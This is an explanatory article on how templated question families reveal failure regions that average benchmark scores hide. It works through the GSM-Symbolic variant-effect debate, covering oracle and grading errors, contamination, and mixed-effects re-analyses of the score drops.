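# Finding hidden failure regions in language model benchmarks by varying question templates

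## What can an average benchmark score hide?

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, is scored this way. This average makes models easy to compare, but very different patterns of failure can produce the same score. A model that scores 97% may make occasional mistakes across many kinds of questions, or it may get most questions of one narrow kind wrong and all the others right.

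A benchmark with one question of each kind cannot separate these cases. Testers can do better by turning a question into a family of related questions. In one short word problem, Mike has 88 eggs and 7 trays that hold 12 eggs each, and the solver must find how many eggs are left over. The trays hold 84 eggs, so the answer is 4. The same reasoning works with a different name, object or tray size. Replacing these details with blanks turns the question into a *template*, which has fixed text or structure, open slots, and a rule that computes the correct answer.

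Each blank is a *slot* with a stated set of allowed values. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this problem with three names, three objects, three surfaces, capacities from 2 to 21, tray counts from 2 to 21 and leftovers from 1 to 10. The rule multiplies capacity by tray count and adds the leftover to get the number of eggs in the question, so the answer always equals the leftover. Filling every slot gives an *instance*, and this template has 3 × 3 × 3 × 20 × 20 × 10 = 108,000 instances. The paper builds on GSM-Symbolic, an earlier set of templates made from GSM8K.

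A *cell* is the set of all instances that share the same values for one or more chosen slots. The 5,400 instances with a capacity of 12 form a cell, and the 270 of those that also have seven trays form a smaller cell. An *oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is correct. Here the oracle is a formula, but elsewhere it may be a solver, a human label or a second language model.

The *failure rate* is the probability that the model answers wrongly, over a stated distribution of instances and over repeated runs. Repeated runs are needed because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same instance correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The rate also depends on how often each instance comes up, which the tester sets by choosing a *sampling distribution*, often a uniform one. A *failure region* is a cell or group of cells where the failure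 rate is far above the family's average.

Software testers had the idea of a failure region long before language models. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) defines it as a cluster of inputs that make a program fail, and describes blocks, strips and isolated points as the three typical shapes. In the egg template, if a model failed at one capacity whatever the number of trays, those failures would form a strip across the grid of capacities and tray counts. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) reports that blocks and strips are more common than points in ordinary software. The analogy to language models is loose because a model may fail on an input only some of the time, whereas the survey counts failure-causing inputs as a share of all inputs. Also, a slot such as a name has no natural order, so the values that cause failures need not be next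 to each other.

### How a small cell disappears

Split the family into cells that do not overlap and that together cover it. Let $P(c)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn instance falls in cell $c$, and $r(c)$ the failure rate inside that cell. Then

$$\text{average failure rate} = \sum_c P(c)\, r(c).$$

The average failure rate weights each cell by its probability, so a cell with a probability of 1% can add at most one percentage point, even if the model fails on it every time.

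Suppose a model makes no errors on 19 of the 20 tray capacities but fails 60% of the time when a tray holds 17 eggs. All capacities are equally likely, so the average failure rate is 1/20 × 0.60 = 0.03, and the model scores 97% on the template. If the template is one of 100 with equal weight, it adds only 0.03 percentage points to the benchmark's error. If the model makes no errors on the other 99 templates, its published score is 99.97%.

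Random testing does not expose the problem quickly either. A random instance has a 1 in 20 chance of using the bad value, and the model still answers 40% of those instances correctly. A test of fifty random instances uses the bad value 2.5 times on average and produces 1.5 wrong answers. About 8% of such tests never use the value, and about 22% produce no wrong answers. A tester who sees one or two errors in fifty has little reason to connect them with the number 17, since the failing instances also differ in name, object and tray count.

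Two models with the same average score can call for quite different precautions. A second model that fails 3% of the time at every capacity would also score 97%. If a user asks each question five times and accepts the majority answer, and the runs are independent, the second model's failure rate drops to about 0.03%, because three or more runs are rarely wrong on the same question. The first model's rate rises slightly, to 3.4%, if every instance with a capacity of 17 fails on 60% of runs, because most of the five answers to those instances are usually wrong.

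Models with nearly equal average scores can differ in how consistently they answer reworded versions of the same question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, reworded benchmark questions without changing their meaning and recorded, for each question $q$, the share $A_q$ of wordings that a model answered correctly. The chance that the model answers all of $k$ randomly chosen wordings correctly is the average of $A_q^k$ over the questions, and the chance that it answers at least one correctly is the average of $1-(1-A_q)^k$. These are equal when $k=1$, but for larger $k$ they depend on how success is spread over the questions. LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B, two small models from Meta, had mean success within 0.1 points of each other on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. However, LLaMA-3 was 10.0 points better at getting all five wordings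 right and 9.3 points worse at getting at least one right. The two measures ranked the models in opposite orders in about half of 118 pairs with nearly equal means.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) shows that a model's overall accuracy can hide poor performance on a small, unlabelled group of cases, because larger groups dominate the average. It reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Such subsets are easier to check in templated questions than in a collection of X-rays, because the template's slots label them in advance.

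The tester chooses the weights $P(c)$, though, and they may not match how often each capacity appears in users' questions. The first model's 97% score assumes that every capacity is equally common. If half of users' tray questions involved 17 eggs, the model would fail on 30% of all tray questions.

### What a wrong answer may reflect

A score sheet records a wrong answer the same way whether it comes from a region where the model fails repeatedly, from random variation between runs, or from a faulty question or grader.

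Rerunning the instance is the obvious way to look for random variation. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems in March and April 2026 and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. They split the variance of a score into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right).$$

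Here $N$ is the number of problems and $R$ is the number of runs on each. The term $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the success probability varies between problems, and $\mu_w$ is the average variance between runs of the same problem. Extra runs shrink only the second term, and most of the uncertainty came from which problems the test contained. Averaged over the models, 79.7% of problems had the same result on all five runs, and unlimited runs would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only about 14%.

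That result comes from one benchmark run with a low randomness setting, and a higher setting would probably produce more accidental failures. It also doesn't show that failures form regions. If a model fails a problem five times out of five, the failure is repeatable on that problem, but only tests on neighbouring problems can show whether the whole cell is weak.

Rerunning one fixed wording can also make a model look steadier than it is. Faghih and colleagues found that answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to a single wording in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For example, when Qwen-3 8B was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, two runs of one wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, while answers to two different wordings did so 17.2% of the time.

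Kim and colleagues filtered out accidental failures by running each instance several times and counting a failure only when the majority vote was wrong. In the three small models they tested, the remaining failures were mostly more concentrated on a few slot values than before, as one would expect if the vote removes chance errors and leaves repeatable ones.

An average score can also count a model as wrong when its answer is right but marked incorrectly, or when the question has no right answer. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen popular benchmarks and found errors in about 5% of GSM8K. One GSM8K problem contradicts itself by starting with ten stalls of cows and later mentioning twenty. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, such faults caused more than half of the apparent model failures. Real failures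 remained after the cleaning, and some had a pattern. When asked which of two events came second, several models from January 2025 named the first one more than 85% of the time. This looks much like a failure region, and it had been hidden among errors that people tended to blame on bad labels.

A template makes this kind of fault more systematic, since one bad rule affects many instances. The egg template, for example, might compute the answer as the remainder when the number of eggs is divided by the capacity. For 88 eggs and trays of 12, this gives 4, which is correct. For 19 eggs, 5 trays and a capacity of 3, it gives 1, although the trays hold 15 and 4 eggs are left over. With a capacity of 2, the rule would mark a correct answer wrong in nine instances out of ten. The tester would see a sharp failure region at small capacities, caused entirely by errors in the oracle.

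Using language models as graders adds randomness. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 full runs of the same 95 tasks on LiveMCPBench, a test of how well models use software tools. Both the model under test and the grader varied between runs, and the grader wrote new marking criteria each time, so the spread cannot be attributed to either one alone. Doubts about test quality are now common enough that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has started a benchmark auditing programme, announced in October by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

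### Why near-perfect scores make this more pressing

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so high and so close together that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a count of 29 out of 60 with high or very high saturation. Even very hard benchmarks now saturate quickly. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI claimed a score of 98% for its new model in the announcement *GPT-6 Astra*.

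When a model scores 98%, the missing 2% could have many causes, such as a type of problem the model cannot do, a bad run, or a flawed question. The score doesn't show which, and a high score on a hard test is not evidence of a hidden failure region. Near the top, few errors remain, and faulty questions can account for a large share of them. According to Vendrow and colleagues, scores usually level off at 90 to 95%, people attribute the remaining errors to label noise, and attention moves to a harder benchmark before anyone has examined those errors.

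Small differences in accuracy also matter more when a model is used heavily. Over a million queries, a model with 99.9% accuracy fails about 1,000 times, while one with 99.999% accuracy fails about 10 times. A test of 1,000 questions is too short to reliably distinguish the two, because the less accurate model has more than a one-in-three chance of answering every question correctly.

### Rate, region, explanation

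People test template families for different purposes, and a method that suits one purpose may mislead for another. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) makes a related distinction for autonomous systems between finding failures, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the probability can achieve all three, because building the estimate also uncovers failures.

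Estimating a failure rate means measuring how often the model fails under a stated sampling distribution, so the tester has to keep track of the probability with which each instance was chosen. If a search spends half its runs on the capacity of 17, the model in the example will fail on 30% of all runs, ten times its true rate of 3%. The search has done well at locating the failures, but the 30% figure is useless as an estimate unless the tester corrects for the uneven sampling.

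Finding a failure region means locating the failures and gathering enough evidence that they recur there. In *QuickScope*, Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown (2026) insist on repeated draws from a suspect template before anyone certifies it as hard, because a search through thousands of questions will always collect some that failed once by chance. The exact failure rate over the whole family need not be known.

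Explaining a failure takes a different kind of evidence. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, point out that a wrong answer on a reasoning test may come from formatting or a calculation slip rather than weak reasoning. They had a language model read the wrong answers, identify the first major error in each and sort the errors into types. Across 83 models and 35 datasets, this produced 17 categories, including computation errors and missing required elements. These labels describe what went wrong in an answer, but finding the cause takes an experiment. In the egg example, the tester could ask for the product of 17 and the tray count on its own, or put 17 into an unrelated problem. If the model still fails, the problem is probably arithmetic with that number, whereas if it succeeds, something about the trays is causing the failure.

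## How is a family of test questions built from a template?

A template is usually made from a question that somebody has already written and solved. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) made templates from 100 questions chosen at random from the 1,319 in GSM8K's test set. It filled each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 instances, or 50 versions of the same 100-question test.

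### From one question to a template

An annotator first marks the question's variables, such as people's names, foods, currencies and numbers. Each variable becomes a slot with its own set of values. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the numbers close to those in the original questions because they wanted to test reasoning rather than arithmetic with large numbers. The annotator then sets conditions that the values must meet together, commonly divisibility, because the answers to grade-school problems are normally whole numbers. Last, the annotator rewrites the worked solution with slots in place of numbers, so that a program can compute the answer to any instance.

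Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, their study of how to search templates for hard instances, print one of these templates in full. A cook can peel a certain number of items a minute and sauté a batch of them in a certain number of minutes. The solver must find how long she needs to peel and sauté a given total. The template has six slots:

| Slot | Meaning | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
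| NAME | the cook | Sophia, Claire, Sarah and others |
| FOOD | what she prepares | shrimps, onions, clams and others |
| N1 | items peeled per minute | 4 to 15 |
| N2 | items in a batch | 20 to 50, in steps of 5 |
| T | minutes per batch | 5 to 20 |
| TOTAL | items to prepare | 60 to 200, in steps of 10 |

There are two conditions: N1 must divide TOTAL, and so must N2. The answer in minutes is the peeling time plus the number of batches multiplied by the time per batch:

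$$\text{answer} = \frac{\text{TOTAL}}{N_1} + \frac{\text{TOTAL}}{N_2} \times T.$$

These four instances meet both conditions:

| N1 | N2 | T | TOTAL | Peeling | Sautéing | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 15 | 3 × 10 = 30 | 45 |
| 8 | 40 | 7 | 120 | 15 | 3 × 7 = 21 | 36 |
| 14 | 35 | 5 | 70 | 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 15 |
| 15 | 45 | 20 | 180 | 12 | 4 × 20 = 80 | 92 |

Now suppose the cook peels 10 items a minute, sautés them in batches of 30 that take 12 minutes each, and has 100 to prepare. Peeling takes 10 minutes. Because 30 does not divide 100, the formula uses 3⅓ batches and gives a total of 50 minutes, but a cook who must sauté the last ten items for the full 12 minutes needs 58. The program must reject this instance. Checking that the answer is a whole number would not catch it, because 50 is a whole number.

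### How conditions reshape the family

The allowed values give 12 × 7 × 15 = 1,260 combinations of peeling rate, batch size and total. Only 131, about 10%, meet both conditions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had the same problem across their templates, so they widened the number ranges slightly to get enough instances. This made three-digit answers somewhat more common than in GSM8K. To check whether larger numbers alone could cause failures, they tested two 2024 models, Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium, on plain addition. Both were almost perfect with numbers of up to four digits.

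The conditions also make the slots depend on one another. Peeling rates of 11 and 13 are on the list but can never occur, because they need totals of 110 and 130, and no allowed batch size divides either number. If the program draws every value uniformly and discards the invalid combinations, rates of 5 and 10 make up 41% of what remains. A rate of 7 makes up only 2%, or about one instance in a set of fifty.

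A rate of 7 occurs only with totals of 70 and 140, so a tester who saw failures at that rate could not easily tell whether the rate or the total caused them. The list of allowed values also overstates what the family covers. A count of valid instances for each value would be more informative. One remedy is to compute the total from the other numbers, as the egg template does. The program would choose a rate and a batch size, then use a common multiple of the two as the total. For a rate of 11 and batches of 20, the smallest such total is 220, just outside the template's range.

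A condition can also exclude valid questions. FinChain, a set of templates for financial problems, includes a template that gives a company's tax expense for the year and the tax it owed at the start and end of the year. The cash the company paid is the expense minus the increase in tax owed. For example, if the expense was $40,000 and the tax owed rose from $6,000 to $9,000, the company paid $37,000. The template requires the final amount owed to be at least as large as the opening amount, which excludes every case in which the amount fell. The formula also works for those cases. They make up only 5% of the possible pairs of amounts, but without them the family can't be used to test whether a model handles a decrease correctly.

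### Who or what writes the template

In hand-annotated sets such as GSM-Symbolic, FinChain and EngTrace, each template fixes the reasoning steps and most of the wording. Names, objects and quantities vary, and a formula computes the answer. To change the number of steps, someone has to write another template with its own formula and checks. For example, Mirzadeh and colleagues started with a question about a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. A harder template lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The next one adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which reduces the total to $18.

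TemplateGSM, another set of grade-school problems, uses templates written by a language model. The same parts vary and stay fixed as in a hand-annotated template, but a model can write many more templates than a team of annotators. Because the same model may write both the question and the rule for its answer, the same mistake about the situation can appear in both, and they will still agree with each other.

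In *DyVal*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) considered having GPT-4 turn their plain generated problems into stories, but left this for future work because they found it hard to verify that the resulting problems made sense.

In their own method, a program builds the structure of each problem as well as its values. The program generates a directed acyclic graph, a network of nodes joined by one-way links that never form a loop. For arithmetic problems, the graph is a tree. Its lowest nodes, the leaves, hold numbers from 1 to 10, and every other node applies an operation to the nodes below it. *Depth* is the number of levels, and *width* is the number of nodes that feed into each operation.

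A tree with depth 3 and width 2 has four leaves and three operations. Suppose leaves A, B, C and D hold 4, 3, 7 and 2. Node E adds A and B to get 7, node F multiplies C and D to get 14, and the top node G subtracts E from F to get 7. The program writes one plain sentence for each node and then asks for the value of G. It finds the answer by working up the same tree, so nobody has to write a separate formula for each structure.

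A tester can make the tree larger, add links or irrelevant descriptions, and present the sentences in order, in reverse or at random. The hardest of the four standard levels has eight leaves and seven operations. Other versions of the program produce equations, logic problems and questions about paths through a network, for seven tasks in all. The structure can vary far more than in GSM-Symbolic, but the sentence patterns and permitted operations stay fixed, and the language is much further from an ordinary word problem.

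*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea more widely, with over 100 generators for algebra, geometry, logic, games and other subjects. Some settings control difficulty, such as the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a word. Others control structure, such as the depth of a proof, or presentation, such as variable names and number formats. The type of task and its rules stay fixed. Each generator comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed answer. This is useful for puzzles with many correct solutions, because comparing answers with a single stored solution would mark the other correct ones wrong.

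Stojanovski and colleagues acknowledge that generators work poorly for some subjects, especially those that require broad knowledge or creativity. They also say that the presentation settings don't affect difficulty. The mathematics does stay equally difficult, but only testing can show whether a model's failure rate also stays the same.

### How errors enter

Some instances satisfy every formal condition but still describe something odd. The sauté template lets a cook peel 15 onions a minute, or one every four seconds, and it includes clams, which are not peeled. The FinChain template has Apple reporting an income tax expense of no more than $50,000. A model that treats these questions as pure arithmetic may not be affected. But if another model's response questions the numbers and gives no answer, the tester will record a reasoning failure that was caused more by the odd scenario than by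 poor reasoning.

Ambiguous wording is worse, because it appears in every instance. The sauté formula assumes that the cook never peels and cooks at the same time, which gives 45 minutes in the first instance above. But the template also allows her to peel 30 items and then peel the rest while those cook, which takes 35 minutes. The template also doesn't specify a unit for the answer.

A wrong formula can pass several automated checks. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a program to confirm that no original value remained in the template's fixed text, that the original values met the conditions, and that the formula reproduced the original answer. The last check tests the formula on only one set of values. Suppose the source question had the values in the first instance above, and an annotator mistakenly multiplied the peeling time by the number of batches. This gives 15 × 3 = 45, which happens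 to be correct. The mistake shows up in the second instance, where the formula also gives 45 but the right answer is 36.

People also read ten random instances of every GSM-Symbolic template. This is a good way to find awkward wording or a formula that fails most of the time, but it is much weaker against rare faults. If one instance in twenty is faulty, ten random instances will miss the fault 60% of the time. A tester can do better by choosing some instances deliberately, including those with the smallest and largest values and those that nearly break a condition.

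After running all their models, Mirzadeh and colleagues rechecked any question that fewer than two had answered correctly. This catches many wrong answer keys, because most models' answers will differ from a wrong key. But an ambiguous question passes if only two of the 25 models happen to interpret it as the annotator did. The check also flags sound questions that almost every model gets wrong, and a reviewer who deleted those as suspicious would remove the failures that the family should reveal.

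Errors can enter after the instance is finished, when a program grades the response. Mondorf and colleagues told models to put the final number after a fixed marker and took the last number in the response as the answer. If a model correctly answers 45 minutes and adds that this is 0.75 hours, the program extracts 0.75 and marks the answer wrong.

Their grading rule for FinChain and EngTrace can also mark a wrong answer correct, because it accepts answers within about 1% of the correct value. Consider a company with a tax expense of $40,000 whose tax owed rises from $8,000 to $8,300, so it paid $39,700 in tax. A model that ignores the change and answers $40,000 is off by $300, which is within the permitted $397, so the program counts its answer as correct. Such instances would make small changes in tax owed look like an easy region. A tester could prevent this by requiring the change to be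 larger than the tolerance, or by asking for an exact answer.

### Do fresh instances protect against contamination?

*Contamination* means that a model has seen test material during training. A model that has memorised a GSM8K question may give the right answer without working it out. Changing the numbers usually makes the memorised answer wrong, so the model can no longer rely on recall.

The protection depends on the number of possible instances. Zhu and colleagues calculate the probability that two independently generated trees are identical. A tree with depth $d$ and width $w$ has $L = w^{d-1}$ leaves and $M = (L-1)/(w-1)$ operations. If the program picks each operation from $k$ possibilities and each leaf value from $n$, the probability of a match is

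$$P = \frac{1}{k^{M}\, n^{L}}.$$ With six operations, ten leaf values, depth 4 and width 2, the probability is about 1 in 28 trillion. (The paper's own figure, about 1 in a quadrillion, is too small, but the difference has no practical effect.) At the easiest level, with depth 2 and width 2, the same formula allows only 600 different trees. A test of 500 samples would then contain about 340 different problems, unless added links or descriptions told the repeats apart.

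Reasoning Gym can repeat questions in some settings, although Stojanovski and colleagues claim that it removes concerns about memorisation because no two generated instances are identical. One of their tasks is to spell a word backwards, and one of their experiments starts with three-letter words. Only 17,576 three-letter strings exist, and far fewer are words, so a long training run must repeat some of them.

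Even when every test question is new, a model may have been trained on others from the same template. Mirzadeh and colleagues have published their templates and generated questions, so anyone can train a model on them. A model trained on thousands of versions of the sauté problem can learn which numbers to divide and multiply without getting better at similar problems with a different story. It would then answer new versions correctly, and a check for repeated questions would not detect the earlier training.

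Developers of training methods use generators to produce practice problems. *TRON* (2026), which generates visual problems for training, lists Reasoning Gym and several similar systems as sources of problems for reinforcement learning, or training that rewards correct answers. *Reasoning Core* (2026) tests training on text made from broad collections of generated problems with worked completions.

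Experiments with small and older models show that training on generated questions raises scores on new ones. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama2-13B-chat, a 2023 model from Meta, on samples from their seven generators. It improved on new samples at the same difficulty and on harder ones. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on newly generated problems, and its rewards rose during training, although part of the early rise came from learning the required answer format.

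Training a model on a single instance of a logic pattern may be enough to change its answers to other instances of that pattern. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *REFORMING THE MECHANISM*, mainly with Qwen-2.5-3B. Stronger training made the change spread more widely within the pattern but did more damage to answers on other patterns. However, all instances of a pattern have the same label (true, false or undetermined), so a model that had merely learned to repeat one label would show much the same result.

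The benefit of training on a set of templates carries over to other questions to varying degrees. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft, on 10,000 questions from 50 templates with one added clause. It improved slightly on different templates of the same difficulty but got worse on templates with two added clauses. Stojanovski and colleagues found larger effects with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. After training on other algebra tasks, its accuracy on a new algebra task rose by 11.7 points to 16.7%, though each test had only 50 problems. Training on algebra, arithmetic and geometry generators also raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 48.5% to 58.2%. Its score on GSM8K rose by only 0.5 points, less than the standard error.

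Gains on tasks that a model has not practised may reflect real skill, and that would not be contamination. But a model can score high on fresh instances either because it has learned to reason or because it has learned one template, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. None of these experiments measured how much either kind of training contributes to the scores of 2026 frontier models.

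A low score on generated questions is not clear evidence that a model had memorised the old benchmark. Zhu and colleagues suggest contamination or poor training data as possible reasons why phi-1.5, WizardMath-13B and Xwin-13B did well on existing benchmarks but scored zero on all seven of their tasks. But some of those tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half the questions right. A score of zero suggests that the models failed to give answers in the format the grading program expected.

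A tester can check for memorised questions by publishing one batch from a template and withholding another. If a later model does clearly better on the published batch, it has probably seen those questions. This comparison cannot detect training on the template itself, which would raise both scores. To detect that, the tester needs to withhold whole templates, with different stories or structures but similar difficulty, and compare scores on them with scores on the published ones. Without this second comparison, a low failure rate on a public family may hold only for that family, and perhaps only for the value ranges its generator uses by default.

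## Do scores fall when only the names and numbers change?

The *variant effect* is the difference in accuracy between original benchmark questions and new instances of the same templates. A model that has memorised the originals should do worse on the new instances. But a model may also do worse because the new numbers are harder to work with, and most of the debate about the variant effect is about how to distinguish these two causes.

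### The 2024 experiment

Mirzadeh and colleagues looked for a variant effect in 25 models from 2023 and 2024. Four came from OpenAI, and the other 21 were open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, with 2 to 27 billion parameters each. Every prompt contained eight worked examples and told the model to solve the problem step by step. Each model answered the 100 original GSM8K questions and all 50 new versions of that set. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

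| Model | Original questions | New instances | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | −11.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | −11.5 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | −7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | −5.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | −3.3 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | −0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | +1.5 |

GSM-Symbolic found that when only the names changed, models' scores on the original questions were close to the middle of their scores on the new versions. Changing only the numbers lowered the average score and made scores more variable, and changing both had the largest effect. The paper treats the drop as a hint of contamination. It also hypothesises that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

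That broader claim rests partly on a different experiment, which added an irrelevant clause to each question. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. Scores fell much further in this experiment, to 77.4% for o1-preview and 18.0% for Phi-3-mini. But an extra clause changes what the solver has to work out, so these results are weak evidence of what happens when only the names and numbers change.

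The largest published drop is probably a mistake. Gemma-7B scored 50.0% on the originals and its instruction-tuned version scored 33.0%, yet both are listed at exactly 25.6% on the new instances. Several other pairs of models also have identical scores. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez reran the test in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) and measured 47.7% for Gemma-7B on the new instances, which reduces its drop from 24.4 points to 0.3.

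### How much of the drop could be chance?

Mirzadeh and colleagues first tested whether chance could explain the drops in score by comparing the 50 new scores with the one original score, which they treated as exact. For Gemma2-9B-it, the 50 scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so their mean had a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the drop of 7.9 points was nearly 19 standard errors. But the original score comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of about 3.4 points. With both errors included, the same drop is only about two standard errors, which is borderline.

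In a 2025 critique, Desi Ivanova and two co-authors argued for a test that treats both scores as uncertain. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept, in a later revision of their paper, that their results are not statistically significant under that test's assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a model that truly understands a question should answer every renamed version correctly, so any variation between versions counts against the model.

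This is a reasonable standard for consistency, but it doesn't show that the average score falls. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of correctly answering any version of a question, including the original. On average, it will miss 20% of the new versions of questions it originally got right, and correctly answer 80% of the new versions of questions it originally missed. Its answers are inconsistent, but there is no variant effect because its expected score is 80% on both the original and new versions.

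Długosz and colleagues re-evaluated 20 of the 21 open-weight models with a method that allows for differences between templates. They left out the OpenAI models because of cost and technical constraints. For each model, they fitted

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V_{ij} + u_i,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of a correct answer to question $j$ from template $i$. $V_{ij}$ is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new instance, so $\beta_1$ measures the variant effect. The term $u_i$ is a *random intercept*, which gives each template its own level of difficulty. A model with both kinds of term is called a *mixed-effects model*.

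The random intercept matters because instances of one template are not independent. A language model that cannot combine the two rates in the sauté template, for example, will probably fail most of its 50 instances. Treating those 50 results as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty. For the same reason, Długosz and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates. They drew 100 templates at random, with repeats allowed, kept all the questions from each, and fitted the equation again. They did this 2,000 times for each model and checked how often the estimated effect changed sign.

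Eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop at the usual 5% level. With 20 tests, about one would reach that level by chance even if there were no effect. After a correction for the number of tests, only phi-2's drop of 20.3 points was still significant.

This is weaker evidence against the variant effect than it may seem. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the new instances, and the average change was a drop of 5.3 points. The models all answered the same questions, so their results are not independent, but the pattern would be odd if the new instances were no harder for them. The test also has limited power. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's drop of 7.1 points was not significant at the 5% level, while Mathstral-7B's drop of 6.9 points was. There are only 100 originals, and generating more instances from the same templates would not make the score on the originals more precise,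 so a firmer answer requires more templates.

Długosz and colleagues are right that the 2024 results did not justify a general conclusion about reasoning. But these results, including the drops that were not statistically significant, are compatible with a modest effect in most of the models. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain because the scores Długosz and colleagues measured differed from the 2024 scores by up to 22 points on the original questions and 27 on the new instances. Different model versions or small differences in the prompt may explain this.

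### When new numbers make a question harder

Changing the numbers in a question can make it harder even when the reasoning steps stay the same. In the phone call problem, the original calculation is 10 × $0.60 + 50 × $0.50 = $31. If the call instead lasts 47 minutes and costs $0.63 a minute for the first 13 minutes and $0.48 a minute after that, the calculation becomes 13 × $0.63 + 34 × $0.48 = $24.51. These multiplications are harder, so a slip is more likely. A person who had never seen either version might do worse on the second, and memorisation could not explain the difference.

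Mirzadeh and colleagues had kept their number ranges close to those in GSM8K to avoid this problem. Długosz and colleagues extracted the integers from both sets of questions and found that those in the new questions were larger overall. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.12. At the size where the gap is largest, the share of integers at or below that size is 12 percentage points lower in the new questions.

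They present this as contradicting the 2024 paper's statement that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly". But that statement is about the number of digits in the final answers, while the K-S test is about the integers in the questions, so both could be true. The test also treats every integer as independent, even though 50 instances come from each template, so its very small p-value overstates the certainty. The shift still matters, because a model has to calculate with the numbers in the question however long the answer is.

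To see whether larger numbers explained the drop, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a number load,

$$\gamma = \sum_n \log_{10} n,$$

where the sum runs over the integers written as digits in the question. In the egg problem, 88 eggs and 7 trays of 12 give a load of 3.87. A version with 213 eggs and 12 trays of 17 gives 4.64. Making any one number ten times larger adds 1 to the load.

They then added the load to the mixed-effects model to separate the variant effect from the effect of larger numbers. The table shows the eight language models that had a significant drop in the first test. An *odds ratio* of 0.5 means that the odds of a correct answer are half as high on a new instance as on an original question from the same template. For example, an 80% chance of a correct answer (odds of 4 to 1) would fall to 67% (odds of 2 to 1). The p-values are not corrected for multiple tests.

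| Model | Change in points | Odds ratio (p) | After allowing for number load (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | −20.3 | 0.23 (<0.001) | 0.31 (<0.001) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | −8.5 | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) |
| Gemma-7B-it | −8.2 | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) |
| Gemma-2-9B | −7.9 | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −7.6 | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) |
| Llama-3-8B | −7.6 | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |
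| Gemma-2B | −7.0 | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |
| Mathstral-7B | −6.9 | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |

After allowing for the load, four models kept a significant variant effect and four lost it, though losing significance doesn't mean the effect disappeared. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so larger numbers may well account for much of its drop. Gemma-2B's rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, and its drop became non-significant mainly because it was already close to the significance threshold. For Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, the estimated effect became slightly stronger.

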